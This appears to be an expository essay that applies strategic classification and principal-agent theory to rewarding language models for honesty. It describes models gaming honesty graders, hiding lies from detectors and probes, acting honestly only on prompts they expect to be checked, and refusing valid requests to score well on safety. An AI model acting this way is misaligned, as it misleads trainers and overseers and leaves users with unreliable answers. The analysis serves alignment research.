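# Honesty incentives and strategic response in agents that can change their own features

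## Background: agents that respond to the rule that judges them

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and change their features in response. A feature is anything about a person or system that the rule can read, such as a credit score, an exam mark or the wording of an email. Lenders, universities and spam filters all apply such rules, and the people they judge have reason to learn which features count and improve them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, gives two examples from college admissions. Applicants can become stronger candidates by studying harder, or merely look stronger by switching schools for a better class rank.

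Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they reward a model for honesty. They usually cannot observe whether a model is saying what it believes, so they reward something they can measure, such as a human grader's verdict, a second model's score or a lie detector's reading. An honesty signal is any measurement that a trainer uses to reward or penalise a model for honesty. A model's score can rise because the model has become more honest, or because it has only learned to look honest to the grader, model or detector. Strategic classification offers a precise way to ask which to expect.

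### The game between judge and agent

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. It begins with a finding from education research that the number of books in the parents' household predicts how well a child does at school. A university could use that number in admissions, but books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. The pattern was real before the university used it. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation from financial policy that a measure stops being good once people aim at it.

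Their model has two players, a judge and an agent (they write "Jury" and "Contestant"). The judge moves first and publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects on the basis of features. An agent with features *x* then looks for the features *x′* that maximise

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

where *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of turning *x* into *x′*. The maximising choice is the agent's best response. The judge cares about a target, some quality of the agent such as the ability to repay a loan, and wants the decisions to match that target as often as possible once every agent has responded. Hardt and colleagues score the judge against the features that the agent started with, since on their assumptions the response changes the appearance and leaves the quality alone. The judge knows the cost function and can work out in advance how agents will react to any given rule. Game theorists call this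 arrangement a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower responds to it.

Suppose a lender reads a single score that runs from 0 to 10 and accepts everyone at 5 or above. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each unit of change in the score costs 0.5. An applicant at 4 pays 0.5 to reach 5 and comes out ahead by 0.5. An applicant at 3.2 pays 0.9 and still gains a little. For someone at 2 the climb would cost 1.5, which is more than acceptance is worth, so that person stays put. The break-even point is 3, where the gain and the cost are both exactly 1, and everyone from 3 upward gets in without any change in their ability to repay. The applicant at exactly 3 is indifferent; under the convention of Hardt and colleagues an indifferent agent does not move, so strictly it is everyone above 3. (They also label rejection −1 and acceptance +1, which makes acceptance worth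 2 in their formulas.)

If the scores were spread evenly over the range, and 5 correctly separated good borrowers from bad ones, the lender now gets one decision in five wrong. Nobody has a score between 3 and 5 after the responses, and a fifth of all applicants sit at exactly 5, because points beyond the threshold cost money and bring no benefit. A lender who foresees this can raise the threshold to 7, which only applicants who started above 5 will find worth reaching.

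That correction works only if the lender knows what it costs to gain a point, and much of the theory depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues obtain their main positive result for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, each state has its own price and the agent pays the difference, so moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For separable costs, they give an efficient algorithm whose accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best that any rule can reach against responding agents. For general costs, even those that satisfy the axioms of a distance, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue a spammer loses by altering a message. Their classifier beat a standard one even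 when the cost estimate was well off and the spammers gamed it only a little.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the rule secret reliably prevents gaming, since details leak and an outsider can often infer a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation using the example of credit scoring, where applicants try to learn and game the classifier even when the lender hides it. This matters for language models, which never receive the grading rule as a document and have access to it only through the scores it produces.

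### What counts as honest

A judge of honesty needs a definition that distinguishes honest answers from true ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both for an agent that answers questions about the value of a variable. An answer is truthful if it states the variable's actual value, and honest if it states the value the agent considers most probable, given its observations and its model of the world.

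Their illustration comes from football. A referee deciding whether a player is offside relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. On one occasion, the linesman mistakenly reports offside and the referee repeats the call. The referee is honest but not truthful, and nobody in the same position could have done better. In another match, the linesmen are flawless, but the referee wrongly suspects that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and disallows the goal. He too is honest but not truthful, though this time the mistake comes from his own false belief, since he had all the information he needed. Under the definitions, an answer can also be truthful but dishonest, as when a referee privately distrusts a linesman, repeats the call anyway to avoid an argument, and happens to be right.

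The definition of honesty requires an agent to report its best guess but not its confidence, and both features affect everything a trainer might do with the definition. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, rain 0.35 and fog 0.25 answers honestly when it says flatly that the sun is shining. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one could read a question differently, for instance as a request for the agent's probabilities, and that honesty would then need another definition. They chose the best guess partly because current language models mostly make plain assertions.

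The definition also assumes that a model has beliefs. Friedl and colleagues represent these as a causal model of the environment and take no position on whether the system has a mind. Even so, developers generally have no precise access to these beliefs, and if they reward only behaviour, they cannot directly reward a model for saying what it believes.

A trainer can, however, reward truth where it can be checked. Friedl and colleagues return to the referee who trusts his linesmen and suppose that an infallible video review checks every decision after the match, and that he is rewarded for each correct call. His best policy is then to say whatever he considers most likely. This is honest by definition, even when he turns out to be wrong, so rewarding truthfulness gives him an incentive to be honest. The argument depends heavily on the review being infallible. If the reviewers make mistakes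 that the referee can learn to predict, he may do better by calling what he expects them to decide than by reporting what he believes.

### From applicants to language models

The table sets the parts of the game beside their closest counterparts in training.

| Part of the game | Loan or school applicant | Language model with a reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Credit score, class rank, books at home | The answer, the visible reasoning and, where a detector reads them, the internal activations |
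| Target | Ability to repay or to study | Honesty, which the trainer usually cannot observe |
| Cost | Money and effort | Any penalty for departing from the starting model, plus the difficulty of reaching the new behaviour by training |
| Rule | The published threshold | The honesty signal that sets the reward |
| Response | The applicant's choice of new features | The change in behaviour that training reinforces |

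The comparison to a model being trained for honesty is an interpretation. Hardt and colleagues prove their theorems about applicants and spammers, and their proofs don't concern such models. The vocabulary carries over easily enough, but anyone applying a theorem to a training run needs to check its assumptions first.

The last row of the table shows the largest difference in mechanism. An applicant reads the rule and thinks before acting, but a language model can arrive at the same kind of response without deliberating, because reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's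 score and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

A model might produce four sampled answers to a question it cannot answer, with a grader awarding 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One answer admits ignorance and passes. Another invents a plausible source and also passes. The other two invent unconvincing sources and fail. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass a value of +1 and each fail a value of −1. The honest admission and the plausible invention receive the same credit because the calculation does not account for why an answer passed. After many rounds, the model will produce more of whatever passes most reliably, even if it has no intention to deceive the grader and no representation of it.

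The same process occurs when models are trained on written grading criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but miss its purpose. Some pad their answers because the rubric rewards completeness, and others refuse valid requests because refusal scores well on safety. The survey attributes the problem to the ambiguity of natural-language criteria, and "is honest about uncertainty" is surely at least as ambiguous as "is complete".

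Other training methods give the model less room to search. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without sampling new ones. The model can still learn flaws in the judgement of whoever ranked the pairs, but it can't test new answers on a grader to find which ones exploit those flaws.

Trainers can also explicitly penalise a model for moving away from the behaviour of a reference model, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, over the new model's answers, how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference. A coefficient, conventionally β, sets the size of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes β as a price on movement, which is very nearly the role of *c*(*x*,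 *x′*) in the game of Hardt and colleagues.

The closest published version of the whole comparison comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. In their Stackelberg game the leader is whoever provides the reward model, the system that scores answers on behalf of users, and the follower is the language model. The follower maximises reward minus β times the divergence from the base model, and its best response has an exact formula. The new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

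*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where *p*(*y*) is its probability under the base model and *r*(*y*) is its reward. Training, on this account, takes the old distribution and tilts it towards high scores, and a smaller β makes for a steeper tilt.

Wang and colleagues show why the leader should anticipate the tilt. Their base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the leader uses these values as the rewards, with β equal to 1, the probability of the neutral answer rises only to about 0.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to about 0.69 and increase the user's average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.69. The leader does better by exaggerating the user's preference than by reporting it faithfully, just as the lender does better with a threshold of 7 than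 with one of 5. Their experiments steer a model's output as it answers, without changing its weights, so they test the formula in a gentler setting than full training.

The same formula applies to an honesty reward, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the base model gives an honest answer 39% of the time, a lie that the grader catches 60% of the time and a lie that the grader misses 1% of the time. The honest answer earns 1 and the caught lie earns 0. The missed lie earns 1.2, because it pleases the grader slightly more than an admission of ignorance does. With β at 1, honest answers rise to about 63% and missed lies to 2%, while caught lies fall to 35%. With β at 0.1, caught lies nearly disappear and honest answers reach 84%, but missed lies make up the other 16%. With β at 0.05, missed lies reach 58%. A trainer who tracked only the rate of caught lies would see steady improvement.

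If the missed lie had earned exactly 1, the same as an honest answer, the ratio of honest answers to missed lies would have stayed at 39 to 1 for every value of β. The penalised optimum keeps answers with equal rewards in the same proportions as the base model. It therefore depends heavily on the base model, and a small difference in reward matters more as the penalty on change weakens. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero whatever its reward.

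### Where the comparison is loose

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts the correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning by strength. Some are the same concept under two names, and some are exact reductions that a theorem guarantees. The weakest are structural analogies, in which two models share a form but the translation either fails to preserve solutions or needs an assumption that does not hold in general. The comparison between most real training runs and strategic classification is a structural analogy, and the assumption most obviously in doubt is that the agent finds its best response.

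In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), one of whom helped found the field, argue that perfectly rational, perfectly informed agents are a brittle foundation for it. Such agents either move exactly to the threshold or do not move, so the data should show the gap and the spike of the lender example. Real data mostly show neither. In an American data set of credit scores from 2003, the distribution runs smoothly across 620, a cutoff lenders commonly used for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Jagadeesan and colleagues concede that the credit data have other possible explanations, because lenders use different cutoffs and look at more than the score.

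A field experiment in Kenya gives more direct evidence. Björkegren and co-authors built an app that imitated a digital credit application and paid participants if it classified them as high earners. Participants who saw the rule's coefficients tended to change their behaviour in the direction the rule rewarded, though their responses varied widely. Those who did not see the coefficients often failed to do so.

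Assuming perfect response is also risky for the judge. In the lender example, a threshold of 7 is ideal if every applicant responds optimally. If half of them never adjust their scores, it produces as many errors as the naive threshold of 5, because it now rejects good borrowers between 5 and 7 who did not know to raise their scores. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-dimensional rules and under mild assumptions, the optimal threshold for perfectly rational agents is at least as high as for any other agents who never spend more than acceptance is worth and never lose out when the threshold drops. It therefore also imposes the greatest social burden, which is the average cost to deserving applicants of being accepted. With the threshold at 7 and everyone responding, that burden averages 0.2 per good borrower, for a loan they already deserved.

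The problem also affects retraining. Many judges update their rule on the data that the previous rule produced, hoping to settle on one that remains optimal for the behaviour it causes. In the simple setting that Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse, such a stable rule exists when every agent is perfectly strategic, but not when any fraction of the agents, however small, never responds. The updates then swing back and forth. Their alternative, noisy response, has each agent respond optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some agents overshoot the threshold and others fall short, so the gap and the spike smooth out and stable rules return. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the wider field, relates the proposal to long-standing objections to the rational representative agent in macroeconomics and sociology.

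Language models also respond imperfectly, but for different reasons than people do. GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, so it can't reinforce a high-reward lie that the model never produces in training. Lambert also reports a finding by Shenfeld and co-authors that when many solutions would earn a high reward, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards those closest to the starting model. Noisy response probably describes this better than exact optimisation does. But the participants in Kenya had far fewer attempts than a training run allows, and no score after each one, so the clumsiness of human applicants offers little reassurance about models.

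The cost of changing also differs. The lender can estimate its applicants' cost but not choose it, whereas a trainer sets part of the model's cost through β, and often sets β to zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes removing the KL term as common practice, on the grounds that this permits freer updates and did not lead to over-optimisation or unstable training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise observes that recent large open systems have converged on leaving it out. However, the experience in *Olmo 3* includes rewards such as those for code that passes test cases, which are hard to earn by appearance alone, and a grader of honesty is easier to satisfy that way. Setting β to zero removes the part of the cost that the trainer controls directly, but some cost remains, given the pull towards the starting model that Shenfeld and co-authors found.

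The order of play can also reverse if the trainer keeps updating the reward model on the language model's latest output. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this case as a Stackelberg game in which the language model leads and the reward model follows by fitting to the data that the language model generates. The lender's analysis assumes a fixed, published threshold, so it fits best where the honesty signal stays frozen for the length of a training run.

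A deeper mismatch lies in the purpose of the reward. A loan applicant has settled preferences and receives an actual loan. Friedl and colleagues point out that economists who design such mechanisms take the agent's preferences as given and make honesty its best option in the situation at hand. Training is meant to shape the agent itself, so that it keeps answering honestly after deployment, when its answers are no longer rewarded. Developers therefore need to know more than how an agent best responds to the honesty signal during training.

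Finally, the agent's features may include its own internals. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Training updates the weights that produce these activations, although probes appeal to trainers because a model's internal workings seem harder to adjust than its words. If the trainer adds the probe's reading to the reward, training can increase the reward by changing the activations as well as the answer, so the activations also become features that can change in response to the rule. Training can therefore influence the probe's measurement, whereas parents who buy books for the attic have no comparable influence over how the university counts them.

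## Gaming, improvement and concealment

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, an agent's response to a rule never changes the quality that the judge cares about. This assumption fits parents who buy books that nobody reads, but not a student who studies harder because an exam counts, since the student knows more afterwards. An honesty reward might likewise make a model more honest. To tell when it does, the theory needs to distinguish responses that improve the quality itself from those that raise only the score.

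Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Some applicants learn of this and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, these applicants improve. If skilled engineers simply tend to contribute more, the extra work raises the applicants' scores without making them more skilled. The company's records of past applicants may look the same in both cases.

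### Improvement as a causal effect

Write *Y* for the target and *f* for the rule. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that *f* incentivises as

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after agents respond to *f*] − E[*Y*],

where E is the average over the population. The first term is a counterfactual. It keeps each agent as it was, alters only the features that the agent chose to alter, and follows the consequences through to the target. Miller and colleagues compare this to a medical trial, with exposure to the rule as the treatment and *I*(*f*) as its average effect on the people who receive it.

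The rule incentivises improvement if *I*(*f*) is above 0 and gaming otherwise. The lender in the earlier example incentivises gaming at any threshold, because no applicant becomes more likely to repay. This classification is a little crude, since a rule that nobody responds to has an *I*(*f*) of 0 and so counts as incentivising gaming. *I*(*f*) is also an average, which can combine agents who improve with agents who get worse, and Miller and colleagues give a second version of the formula for agents who start with particular features.

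A judge who tries to avoid gaming by ignoring every feature that doesn't cause the target may discard a feature that encourages improvement. Miller and colleagues construct an example in which a rule uses only a non-causal feature and still produces improvement. A feature *X* causes the target *Y*, and *Y* causes a second feature *Z*. In the software company, *X* might be hours of practice, *Y* skill and *Z* open-source contributions. *Y* equals *X* plus random noise, and *Z* equals *Y* plus random noise. The company sets each applicant's score equal to *Z*.

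An applicant can change *X* by an amount *a*₁ and *Z* by an amount *a*₂, at a cost of

½(*C*₁₁*a*₁² + 2*C*₁₂*a*₁*a*₂ + *C*₂₂*a*₂²).

The numbers *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ determine how fast the cost of each change grows when it is made alone, while *C*₁₂ determines how making one change affects the cost of the other. When *C*₁₂ is negative, making both changes costs less than the sum of their separate costs. Miller and colleagues scale the costs so that *C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂² equals 1.

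The applicant maximises *a*₂ minus the cost. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives *C*₁₁*a*₁ + *C*₁₂*a*₂ = 0 and *C*₁₂*a*₁ + *C*₂₂*a*₂ = 1, and the solution is *a*₁ = −*C*₁₂ and *a*₂ = *C*₁₁. Skill rises one for one with practice, so *I*(*f*) = −*C*₁₂. The table shows the results for three sets of costs.

| Cost matrix | Change in practice (*X*) | Change in contributions (*Z*) | *I*(*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
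| [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.25]] | +0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1.25]] | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

The score rises by 1 in every row, so the company cannot tell the rows apart by score. With the first set of costs, raising contributions by 1 would cost 0.625 without practice, but costs 0.5 in total when combined with half a unit of practice. Applicants therefore practise because it lowers the cost of contributing. With the last set, practice raises the cost of contributing, and the rule leaves the company with worse engineers than if it had never announced one. Only the costs differ between rows, since the rule and the causal relationships stay the same.

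The zero in the middle row depends on the assumption that applicants set *X* and *Z* separately, so extra practice doesn't by itself produce extra contributions. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, instead let a change in one variable affect everything downstream of it, and assume that agents plan for this. For the same chain, with no interaction between the costs, the best response divides the agent's changes between the cause and the measured feature in the ratio α to 1, where α is the strength of the target's effect on the measured feature. If the agent's budget allows an improvement of at most 1, the actual improvement is about 0.1 when α is 0.1, about 0.71 when α is 1, and above 0.99 when α is 10.

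Yan and colleagues illustrate this with recommendation letters for doctoral programmes. A letter does not cause research ability, but applicants can't easily alter their letters directly, so the easiest way to get a better one may be to do better research. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) similarly obtains an agent that never games by making improvement easier than gaming, and one that never improves by making gaming easier.

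A trainer who rewards expressions of uncertainty faces the same problem as the company. Such expressions are mostly a consequence of honesty, as contributions are a consequence of skill. Rewarding them could make a model more honest if the easiest way for it to learn to express doubt in the right places is to use its own estimate of how reliable its answers are. It could instead teach the model to use a few stock phrases. The trainer would have to know which of these is easier to learn, which is a causal question. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always find a rule that incentivises improvement could also work out which features cause which.

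### Rewarding one task among several

The interaction term *C*₁₂ has an older history in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay for a job with several parts when only some of them are measurable. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Teachers might also cheat. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing test answers to her students to improve her own rating.

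In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can test, and higher-order thinking, which it cannot. Teachers put some effort into both even without a bonus. When the school introduces a bonus for test results, effort on higher-order thinking changes in proportion to −*C*₁₂, as practice did in the software example. The bonus raises effort on both if teaching one makes the other easier, but reduces effort on higher-order thinking if the two compete for the teacher's time.

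Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus. When the tests measure basic skills without error, their formula reduces to

*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the school of a little more basic skill and a little more thinking. Suppose both are worth 1 and *C*₂₂ is 1. The best bonus is 1 if the tasks don't interact, 1.5 if *C*₁₂ is −0.5 and 0.5 if *C*₁₂ is 0.5. If thinking were worth 3, that last figure would become −0.5, and the school would do best to penalise high test scores even though it values what they measure. Noisy tests shrink the bonus towards zero when teachers dislike risk.

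Holmstrom and Milgrom model a contractor who remodels a home. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without these. The contractor divides one pool of attention between speed and quality, so any bonus for speed, however small, shifts all of that attention to speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

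The fixed wage works only because the contractor enjoys a certain amount of work and will divide that time as the client prefers. Similarly, a language model may already have some tendency to be honest from earlier training when an honesty reward is introduced. Rewarding the part of honesty that a grader can check, such as citing sources that exist, could strengthen or weaken that tendency.

The assumption of a single pool of attention is harder to apply to models, because being honest about chemistry does not leave a model less able to be honest about history. Competition does arise within a single answer, where a model cannot both guess confidently and admit that it does not know. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the reward for whatever competes with it. If users give higher ratings to confident answers, a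 trainer who wants more admissions of ignorance could give those ratings less weight, which requires no method of detecting dishonesty.

### Which kinds of effort a rule can induce

Judges can often measure several features, and a combination of them might succeed where each alone would fail. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when this is possible. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among actions, each of which can raise several features at once. The judge sees the features but not the effort behind them.

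In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. Studying is therefore the less effective way to raise either score, and a student graded only on the test would do best by cheating. If the two scores count equally and rise in proportion to effort, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test makes up between a third and two thirds of the grade.

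Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 an hour. The student can match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the scores further. No choice of weights can make studying the better option, and no more elaborate grading scheme can either, as long as it never lowers a student's grade for scoring better on everything.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the features makes the desired effort optimal unless the agent can replace it with a mixture of activities that takes less effort and does at least as well on every feature. Whenever any permitted scheme can induce a given division of effort, a linear scheme can too, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights. The agent's effort budget and how quickly returns to effort diminish affect which weights are right, but not whether such weights exist.

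Combining signals helps because a real improvement tends to show up in many of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan observe that a restaurant can pay for favourable reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both its ratings and its number of visitors. A trainer could look for honesty signals with the same property. One might be whether cited sources support a claim, and another whether the model gives the same answer when a user rephrases the question. A model may pass the first test with a plausible but invented source and the second with a memorised stock reply, but saying what it believes would tend to help it on both.

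The theorem also shows that no weighting of the signals will make honesty the best response if a single trick, such as a tone that every grader finds persuasive, raises all of them with less effort than honesty does. Adding another grader with the same weakness won't help. The result assumes that the judge knows how much each action contributes to each feature, and that the agent optimises perfectly. Unlike a teacher, who can list most of the ways to cheat on a test, a trainer usually learns of a model's ways to satisfy a grader only after they appear in training.

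Kleinberg and Raghavan sort actions into ones the judge wants and ones it does not. The later thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) studies agents that can game and improve at once, with a classifier that sees only the feature values they report. It shows that some linear rule classifies every agent correctly and accepts every agent that can improve enough to qualify.

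### Concealment

The definition of *I*(*f*) and the classroom model both put everything that fails to raise the target into one category. That category is too broad for honesty, because it groups a model that adds needless citations to honest answers with one that keeps lying but stops mentioning the lie in its visible reasoning. Both have gamed the grader, but only the second is hiding something, and it leaves its trainer less informed than before.

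Concealment is gaming in which the dishonesty remains and the evidence of it disappears. *The Algorithm Game*, by the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), also defines gaming as a change that moves an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is meant to estimate, and gives examples from outside AI. Someone in a wellness programme can game it by buying carrots and never eating them, or by strapping a fitness tracker to the dog. Both create false evidence of good health. Volkswagen's emissions fraud was concealment, because the company fitted some of its cars with software that falsified their emissions during inspections, so the cars passed while they continued to pollute.

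Bambauer and Zarsky count only intentional acts as gaming, though any knowing attempt to change how the proxy measures someone qualifies. Miller and colleagues do not require intent. Their definition suits trained models better, because reinforcement learning can remove the evidence of a lie without the model intending it.

A fall in the number of flagged answers can reflect either improvement or concealment. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them dishonest, and a detector flags 15 of the 20 and never flags an honest answer. The detector's true positive rate, the share of deceptive answers that it flags, is 75%. The trainer penalises flagged answers, and after training the detector flags only 3. The model may have improved, so that it now gives 4 dishonest answers and the detector still catches three quarters of them. Or it may still give 20 but conceal them better, so that the true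 positive rate has dropped to 15%. The flag count is the same in both cases, so to distinguish them the trainer needs evidence about the unflagged answers from a source other than the detector.

Concealment also makes the detector less reliable for later use, which other gaming need not do. The trainer who penalises those flags may have planned to monitor the finished model with the same detector. If training has produced the second outcome, the detector now misses 17 lies in every 20, and anyone who relies on its old success rate will badly overestimate the model's honesty.

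### Four hard cases

Some responses to an honesty reward do not fit neatly under gaming, improvement or concealment. How they are classified depends heavily on which target the trainer has chosen.

Suppose training leads a model to add "I could be wrong" to its answers without changing what it believes. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it gives the model's best guess, so adding a hedge to an already honest answer does not make it more honest. If the grader rewards hedges, the score rises anyway. This is gaming without concealment, since there was no dishonesty to hide. If the model did not believe its answer, the hedge may make a lie look like an honest mistake, which is concealment.

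A trainer who also wants the model to convey its confidence would instead count the extra hedges as an improvement, if they appear where the model's confidence is low. When the model puts sunshine at 40%, the answer "probably sunny, but I'm far from sure" gives the user more information than "sunny". If the model adds the same caveat to answers it holds at 95% and at 40%, the caveat carries no information about its confidence.

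A model can stop lying by declining to answer. Bambauer and Zarsky call the equivalent in people avoidance, and their examples include smugglers who choose routes without checkpoints. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions honestly and lies on the other 30. Training might teach it to decline those 30, or to decline all 100. Both changes remove every lie, so a trainer who aims only to reduce the number of lies would rate them as equal improvements. If the trainer instead aims to raise the share of questions answered honestly, the first change makes no difference and the second lowers that share from 70% to zero.

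Neither target is quite right by itself. Silence is better than a lie for a user who might have acted on the lie, but worse than an honest answer. Saying "I don't know" also differs from declining to answer, because it is a claim about the model itself, and it may be false if the model is withholding a best guess. A model that learns to claim ignorance falsely instead of lying about the world has replaced one kind of dishonesty with another, concealment, which is harder to check.

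A model can learn to be more honest only on prompts where it expects a check, much as Volkswagen's software reduced exhaust emissions when it detected a test. Suppose a model answers honestly 70% of the time, and a trainer checks 10% of its answers, on prompts that the model can learn to recognise. After training, the model is honest on all of the checked prompts and still on 70% of the rest. The measured honesty rate has risen from 70% to 100%, but the true rate over all prompts has risen only to 73%.

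This is improvement by the formal definition, because *I*(*f*) is 0.03, which is above 0. That figure averages two different responses. The model has become more honest on the checked prompts. Its behaviour on the others is unchanged, but the checks no longer give a fair picture of that behaviour, so the overall response is also concealment. The version of the formula for agents with particular features, applied to prompts instead of people, gives an improvement of 0.3 where the model predicts a check and 0 where it does not, so a user who asks an unchecked question gets no improvement.

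The hardest case for the definitions is a model whose beliefs change until its false statement is sincere. Suppose graders reward a model for stating that a certain drug is safe. At first the model gives this a probability of 20%, so the statement is a lie. Training then raises this probability to 80%. The drug is no safer and the model makes the same statement, but the model is now honest because it says what it considers most likely.

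A model rewarded for making false statements may come to believe them. If the trainer's target is honesty, this is an improvement rather than concealment, because the model now says what it believes and a perfect lie detector would correctly find no lie. Yet hardly any trainer would want this outcome, because people value honesty in an informant largely when the informant's beliefs are worth having. Honesty alone is therefore the wrong target. A trainer can rule this outcome out by also requiring the model's beliefs to stay accurate, and measuring honesty and accuracy separately. Experiments would have to show whether rewards for false statements really do change a model's beliefs, or leave a model that still represents the truth and says something else.

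### Whose word is "gaming"?

Miller and colleagues write that calling a response gaming or improvement often carries a moral judgement, and that "good" and "bad" usually mean good or bad for whoever operates the system. They cite two studies of people who live with such systems.

Malte Ziewitz's ethnography studies British consultants who help websites rise in search results. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises it, beginning with a case from 2011, when *The New York Times* exposed the American retailer JC Penney for having irrelevant pages link to its website to raise its Google ranking. Google responded by pushing the site far down the results. This looks like a clear case of gaming, but the consultants Ziewitz studied spent much of their time working out for themselves which techniques Google would regard as legitimate. Kozlowska asks whether it might be acceptable to trade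 links but not to pay for them, and whether it should matter if a struggling small business does it instead of a large retailer.

For *When Users Control the Algorithms* (2019), Burrell, Kahn and colleagues collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm and coded a sample of them. Some users had noticed that replying to a politician's tweet to condemn it helped spread it, because the algorithm seemed to count all attention alike. They urged one another to post screenshots instead. For Twitter, this removes a signal that the algorithm relies on, while for the users it corrects the algorithm's mistake of treating criticism as support. Burrell and colleagues argue that definitions of gaming tend to take the platform's point of view, and that people have a legitimate interest in controlling the systems that classify them. They also acknowledge that organised harassment uses similar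 techniques.

Bambauer and Zarsky had already tried to treat "gaming" as a neutral term. They write that people who game a system range "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble", and that nearly everyone does it. For example, students take crash courses for admission tests, and sober drivers take back roads on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints.

The objection is right about the label, but it doesn't refute Miller and colleagues' definition. Once someone has fixed a target, whether a response raises it is a question of fact, and the answer is the same for the judge and the judged. JC Penney's links did not make its pages more relevant, whatever one thinks of Google. But the judge does choose the target, and people can reasonably dispute that choice. Twitter's users were in effect disputing it, since they didn't think the platform should be promoting attention.

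The same separation applies to language models, where gaming an honesty reward can be harmless. If a grader wrongly marks a true and honest answer as a fabrication, the model may learn to add a sentence of explanation that gets the answer accepted. This is gaming in the technical sense because the score rises without any gain in honesty, but the explanation probably helps the user. Concealment is different because, by definition, the model is still dishonest, and the trainer can no longer see the dishonesty. Burrell and colleagues' defence of users rests on human dignity and autonomy, so extending it to a model that hides its lies would need a separate argument.

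Ziewitz's consultants faced a boundary between improvement and gaming that the search engine could move, and a trainer can move that boundary too. A trainer who waits for the results and then calls the welcome changes improvement and the unwelcome ones gaming has not tested anything. The trainer has to decide beforehand what counts as honest, on which prompts, and how to count a refusal.

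## Causal and correlational signals of honesty

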